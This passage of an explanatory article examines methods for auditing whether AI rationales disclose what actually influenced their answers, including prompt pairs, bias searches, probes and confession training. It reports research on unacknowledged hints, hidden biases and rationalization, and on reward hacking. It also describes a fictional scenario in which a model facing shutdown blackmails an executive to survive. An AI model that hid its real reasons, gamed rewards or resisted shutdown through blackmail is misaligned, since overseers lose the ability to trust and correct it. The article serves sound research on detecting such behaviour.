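Suppose one of the silent rationales makes five claims, about the patient's breathlessness, fast pulse, swollen leg, recent flight and clear chest X-ray. Her doctors knew all five at admission. The audit that Zhang and colleagues designed for forecasts would flag none of them as too late and would report a leaked weight of zero, however much the autopsy had affected the answer.

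The audit can also miss remembered outcomes because of how Shapley values are calculated. They add up to the difference between the model's score when it sees all the claims and its score when it sees none. If the model remembers the outcome, it already scores well with no claims, so the total that the audit divides among the claims excludes the benefit of that memory. Claude Sonnet 4's leaked weight of 1.0% on older questions without search could therefore mean that it relied little on later events or that it seldom wrote them down.

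Comparing two rationales may not help either. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) examined 71 pairs in which a model reached opposite answers to the same question. The rationales in these pairs had an average similarity of 0.784, which was 96% of the similarity within pairs that had the same answer. Rationales for unrelated questions scored 0.140. Usually only the final attribution changed, except with GPT-4o, whose reasoning also changed noticeably.

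Deleting steps from a rationale to see whether the answer changes can be a misleading test of whether the model relied on them. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) checked a test of this kind against human judgements of which rationales were faithful. The test's AUROC was 0.349, worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. It probably gives better reasoning a lower faithfulness score, because a model that can solve a problem will recover the answer when a step is missing, while one that has only rationalised an answer may not.

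Angdembay and colleagues also give an example of reliance that even a careful reader could not have caught. Llama-3.1-8B answered E to an algebra question without a hint. When given a hint towards the correct answer, B, it produced a sound-looking derivation of B that never mentioned the hint.

### Searching for influences nobody suspected

A prompt pair tests only a cue that somebody already suspects. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for others in three kinds of decision: whether to interview a job candidate, approve a loan or admit a student. Their procedure works roughly as follows:

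1. A program sorts the applications into ten groups of similar ones and takes three from each. A language model reads these 30 and proposes features that might affect the decision, such as the applicant's religion or tone.
2. For each feature, a language model edits applications into two versions, one that promotes the feature and one that plays it down. A judge model discards features whose edits change something else as well. It discarded 42% of them.
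3. The model under test decides on both versions. Where the decisions differ, another judge checks whether either rationale cites the feature as a reason.
4. The program drops any feature that the rationales cite in more than 30% of those pairs. It reports the others if the differences run significantly in one direction.

The statistical test in the last step, McNemar's, ignores pairs with the same decision. If $b$ pairs went in favour of the feature and $c$ went against it, the test statistic is

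$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

An irrelevant feature should produce about as many flips in one direction as in the other, because chance flips tend to cancel out. This expected balance serves much the same purpose as the neutral phrase in the hospital audit.

The researchers tested seven models on 1,336 job applications, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications. Most of the effects that the models didn't mention were between 2 and 6 percentage points. Among these, the gender effects all favoured women, and the race or ethnicity effects all favoured minority applicants. The search also found influences that an auditor might not have thought to check. QwQ-32B favoured Spanish speakers by 4.0 points for a software job that didn't require Spanish, and two Gemma models favoured loan applications written in a formal tone.

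To check the method, the researchers instructed one model to apply a bias secretly or openly. The method found 34 of the 40 secret biases and correctly dropped all 40 open ones. The method is less reliable on individual cases. In the researchers' main example, Claude Sonnet 4 decided differently on two loan applications that differed only in a sentence about religion. Claude treated the applicant's debts as insurmountable in one rationale and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the other, and cited religion in neither. Across 2,500 applications, Claude approved the minority-religion versions 3.7 percentage points more often.

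That effect and the reported p-value imply that about 350 pairs had different decisions, with roughly 220 favouring the minority religion and 130 favouring the other. The excess is only about 90, so most of the flips may have been chance, possibly including the one in the example. This also affects the figure for silence. Claude cited religion in 12.4% of the flipped pairs, or about 44. If all 44 were among the 90 or so that religion explains, Claude acknowledged its influence in nearly half of those cases. The researchers ran each version only once, so their data can't show which flips religion caused.

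The search also counts a dismissal, such as "not a factor", as a mention. Grok 4.1 Fast often noted an applicant's background and called it "irrelevant to financial underwriting". If the background did change the decision, the statement was a false denial, but the search would count it with honest admissions and might drop the feature. An auditor should count admissions and denials separately.

The search can also miss an influence if the first model never proposes it. Auditors can add influences they suspect to the list, which for a hospital would include treatments, dates of death and the order of facts in a summary. But the search cannot remove an outcome that a model has memorized.

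### Finding where a cue acts

Once a prompt pair has shown that a cue matters, an auditor may want to know how it affects the reasoning. Macar and colleagues did this for hints that the rationale never mentions:

1. Take a rationale that the model wrote with the hint, and cut it off after the first sentence.
2. Attach this fragment to the same question without the hint.
3. Let the model continue from there 100 times, and count how often it reaches the hinted answer.
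4. Repeat with the first two sentences, then the first three, and so on.

The hint is no longer in the prompt, so any increase in the hinted answer must come from the sentences the model wrote when it could see the hint. Suppose the diagnosis aid, running without the autopsy result, names a clot in 5% of runs, but in 35% when it is given ten sentences that it wrote after seeing the result. Those sentences carry some of the result's influence, even if none of them mentions it.

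However, fragments of any rationale that leads to a clot diagnosis would push later runs toward that diagnosis, whether or not the rationale relied on the autopsy. The auditor should therefore repeat the steps with fragments from rationales that reached the same diagnosis without the autopsy, and compare the results. The method also takes a lot of computation, since a rationale of 50 sentences requires 5,000 continuations.

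In a second experiment, the same researchers studied how Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview candidates for an information technology job. They changed only the name on each résumé, to suggest a Black or white man or woman. The model's rationales almost never mention ethnicity or gender in such tests. The researchers generated 500 rationales for each version, grouped similar sentences and measured how much each group of sentences changed the chance of an interview. Calling a candidate overqualified, for example, made an interview less likely. Sentences that helped a candidate tended to be more common for Black women than for white men, though the correlation was weak (0.25).

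On average, the choice of sentences accounted for 77.5% of the difference in decisions between those two groups. This estimate came from a regression rather than resampling, so it may include sentences that merely state a decision the model had already reached. Still, it suggests that the effect of a cue the model doesn't mention can be looked for in its choice of sentences. The name may have affected decisions through ordinary judgements such as "overqualified", each of which would seem reasonable to someone who read only one rationale.

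### Evidence from inside the model

In 2025 Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal signals combined to produce its answers. *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps* describes a test in which they gave the model a hard calculation and a wrong solution, then asked it to check the solution. The model's written explanation presented a calculation that supported the wrong solution, but the trace indicated that the model had worked backwards from that solution. For example, if the last step multiplies a number by 5 and the user expects 4, a model can work back to 0.8 and then present 0.8 as something it had calculated. A reader's comment on Anthropic's post *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* compares this to how Claude writes verse, choosing the rhyming word first and then building a line that ends with it.

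This is unusually direct evidence about a single answer, and the researchers confirmed it by changing the prompt. They left open whether the method can reliably distinguish honest from dishonest reasoning in ordinary use.

Probes take much less computation to run. A probe is a small classifier that predicts something about a model's behaviour from its activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) trained probes on three models with between 4 and 8 billion parameters. They kept only rationales that did not mention the hint. Among answers that matched the hint, the probe had to separate those the hint had changed from those the model would have given anyway.

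Probes applied at the end of the rationale outperformed GPT-5-nano, which had read the whole prompt and rationale. The advantage was large for Qwen and Gemma and smaller for Llama. GPT-5-nano is a small model, so a stronger model might have narrowed the gap. Probes applied before the model generated any text predicted which answers the hint would change, with AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.82.

In the same paper, a probe could identify the hinted option from Qwen's and Gemma's activations at the end of the rationale more than 86% of the time, and its accuracy remained high even when the model had not followed the hint. Finding the autopsy's diagnosis in the aid's activations would therefore not show that the aid had used it.

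Two features of the training data limit what these probes can do for a hospital. Mirtaheri and Belkin labelled each case by comparing one run with the hint to one run without it. They used no neutral control, so some of the "changed" answers may have been close decisions that any edit could have changed. They also note that a model may process a correct hint differently from a misleading one, and hindsight cues are usually correct.

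The source of a probe's training cases also matters. Angdembay and colleagues trained probes on rationales from models told to answer first and justify the answer afterwards. These probes failed to detect the rationales that human annotators considered unfaithful. Probes trained on answers that an unacknowledged hint had changed did work in some settings. An auditor who wants to detect unacknowledged use of autopsies should therefore collect real examples of it, and the prompt pair is the obvious way to get them.

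### Mentions of cues that had no effect

A model's rationale can also cite a cue that did not affect the answer. In *Making LLMs Say What They Think*, Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) counted both this error and the failure to cite a cue that did. They used a probe to estimate whether a misleading hint had influenced each answer, and another language model to judge whether the rationale cited the hint as an influence. The figures are percentages of all answers.

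| Model | Used and mentioned | Used, not mentioned | Mentioned, not used | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.8 | 27.0 | 4.6 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 3.7 | 10.1 | 9.0 | 77.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 9.0 | 29.9 | 2.0 | 59.1 |

All three models more often failed to mention the hint's influence than falsely admitted it. But when Qwen's rationale credited the hint, the probe found no influence in 71% of cases (9.0 of 12.7 percentage points). That figure is uncertain because the probes were wrong on between 9% and 17% of held-out cases, which could produce most of Qwen's apparent false admissions.

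Macar and colleagues found in a different setting that stated reasons can have little effect on a decision. In their fictional scenario, a model learns that a company will shut it down and can blackmail the executive responsible. Some of the reasoning that led to blackmail included sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". The researchers removed these sentences and let the model continue, repeating this until the idea stopped reappearing. These sentences were easier to eliminate than any other kind, and removing them hardly changed the decision. The model may still have had a survival motive that it did not write down, but the sentences were poor evidence of one.

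The hospital's auditor should therefore also read the rationales for the 760 answers that did not change. If 60 of them cite the autopsy as a reason, a reviewer who trusted every admission would flag 150 cases, although the autopsy had changed the answer in only 50 to 90 of them. Some of the 60 may be accurate, since the aid could have used the autopsy to confirm a diagnosis it would have made anyway. The version with a false autopsy result can help identify those.

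### Training models to admit influences

Developers can also try to get a model to disclose what influenced its answers. Turpin and colleagues collected cases in which a cue had changed an answer by Llama 3.1 8B but the model's reasoning did not mention it. They had another model rewrite the reasoning to say that the cue had influenced the answer, then trained Llama on the rewritten versions. They trained it on only two kinds of cue and tested it on others, such as a professor's supposed opinion.

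In a harder test, they then trained the model further with rewards for following cues to wrong answers. A second version had first learned to ignore cues, and a third had no preparation. The table covers kinds of cue left out of the preparation. "Undetected use" is the share of all answers that followed a cue without admitting it.

| Preparation | Admission rate before rewards | Admission rate after rewards | Undetected use after rewards |
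|---|---|---|---|
| none | 8% | 11% | 88% |
| learned to ignore cues | 4% | 1% | 99% |
| learned to admit cues | 43% | 94% | 6% |

By the end, all three versions followed the cues almost every time, so only admitting it could reduce undetected use. Before the rewards, learning to ignore cues had worked better, reducing undetected use from 9% to 2.5%, compared with 6% for learning to admit them. A hospital whose aid gains nothing from using autopsies might prefer to train it to ignore them, if a prompt pair confirms that it does.

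An admission is useful only if the model doesn't make it every time. Before the reward training, the model trained to admit cues correctly did not report being influenced by 97% of the unfamiliar cues that had not affected its answer. Late in the reward training, it admitted influence almost regardless of whether the cue had affected its answer. These admissions were accurate once every answer followed the cue, but a reviewer could no longer use them to identify affected cases. The model also produced similar language on questions with no cue.

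Hong and colleagues rewarded models for agreeing with the probe instead. In their hint experiments, this changed what the models reported but not how they reached their answers, which is what an auditor would want. But a model trained this way also learns any mistakes the probe makes.

A different approach is to ask the model for the admission separately. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that writes a report after its answer. The report lists the instructions the answer should have followed and assesses whether it followed them. Training rewards the report only for honesty, and nothing in it affects the reward for the answer. In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases.

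The 4.4% is a share of all cases, including those in which the model followed instructions. If the model had broken instructions in 20% of cases, it would have failed to confess more than a fifth of its violations. OpenAI calls the method a proof of concept and attributes nearly all the missed confessions to confusion, for example when the model didn't realise that it had made a mistake.

This is a serious limitation for hindsight cues. If the diagnosis aid was told to ignore an autopsy but quoted it, it could report doing so. If the autopsy only made it recall more facts about clots, it may not detect any influence to report. The training also uses no record of what really happened. It rewards reports that a judge model finds accurate and well supported, and the judge can't correct a report about an influence that left no trace in the text. An auditor could instead use prompt pairs to check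 a sample of the confessions.

Developers can sometimes learn which shortcuts a task rewards without relying on a model to admit using them. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) compares models trained through rewards with models whose weights stay fixed while a program searches for a better prompt. When the search found a prompt that reliably exploited a flaw in the scoring, the prompt often described the exploit in detail. The trained models' rationales mentioned it less consistently, and usually in passing. Such a prompt is evidence that a task can be exploited, but not that the hospital's own aid uses the same exploit.

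### What an auditor can establish with different access

An auditor who has only the aid's past answers and rationales can date each claim to catch any hindsight the aid wrote down. But a late fact in a rationale may not have affected the answer, and the absence of late facts from a rationale is not evidence that the aid didn't use them. The most valuable outputs at this level of access are answers that the hospital saved from a live trial.

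By repeating queries, an auditor can measure reliance on any cue that they can remove or replace, whatever the rationale says. With a neutral control, they can estimate how many answers the cue changed and set bounds on how many of those changes went unmentioned. With many runs per file, they can also estimate how likely it is that the cue decided a particular case. Finding no change is less conclusive, because the file may still contain a proxy for the cue. The auditor must also ensure that the supplier does not update the model between the two queries in a pair. Tracing a cue through the rationale also requires the supplier to reveal the full reasoning and let the auditor restart it from a chosen sentence.

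An auditor who has the model's weights can do all of this without the supplier's permission and can also examine the activations. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) recommends checking explanations by intervening on a model's internals, for example by copying activations from one run into another and seeing whether the answer changes. This gives stronger evidence of reliance than a probe does. The auditor can also train two copies of the model further, one with the outcomes and one without, as Zhang and Stadie did with their planted documents. But the auditor still has no version of the original model that was never trained on text about the outcome, so a live trial remains the most dependable check on what the model has memorized.
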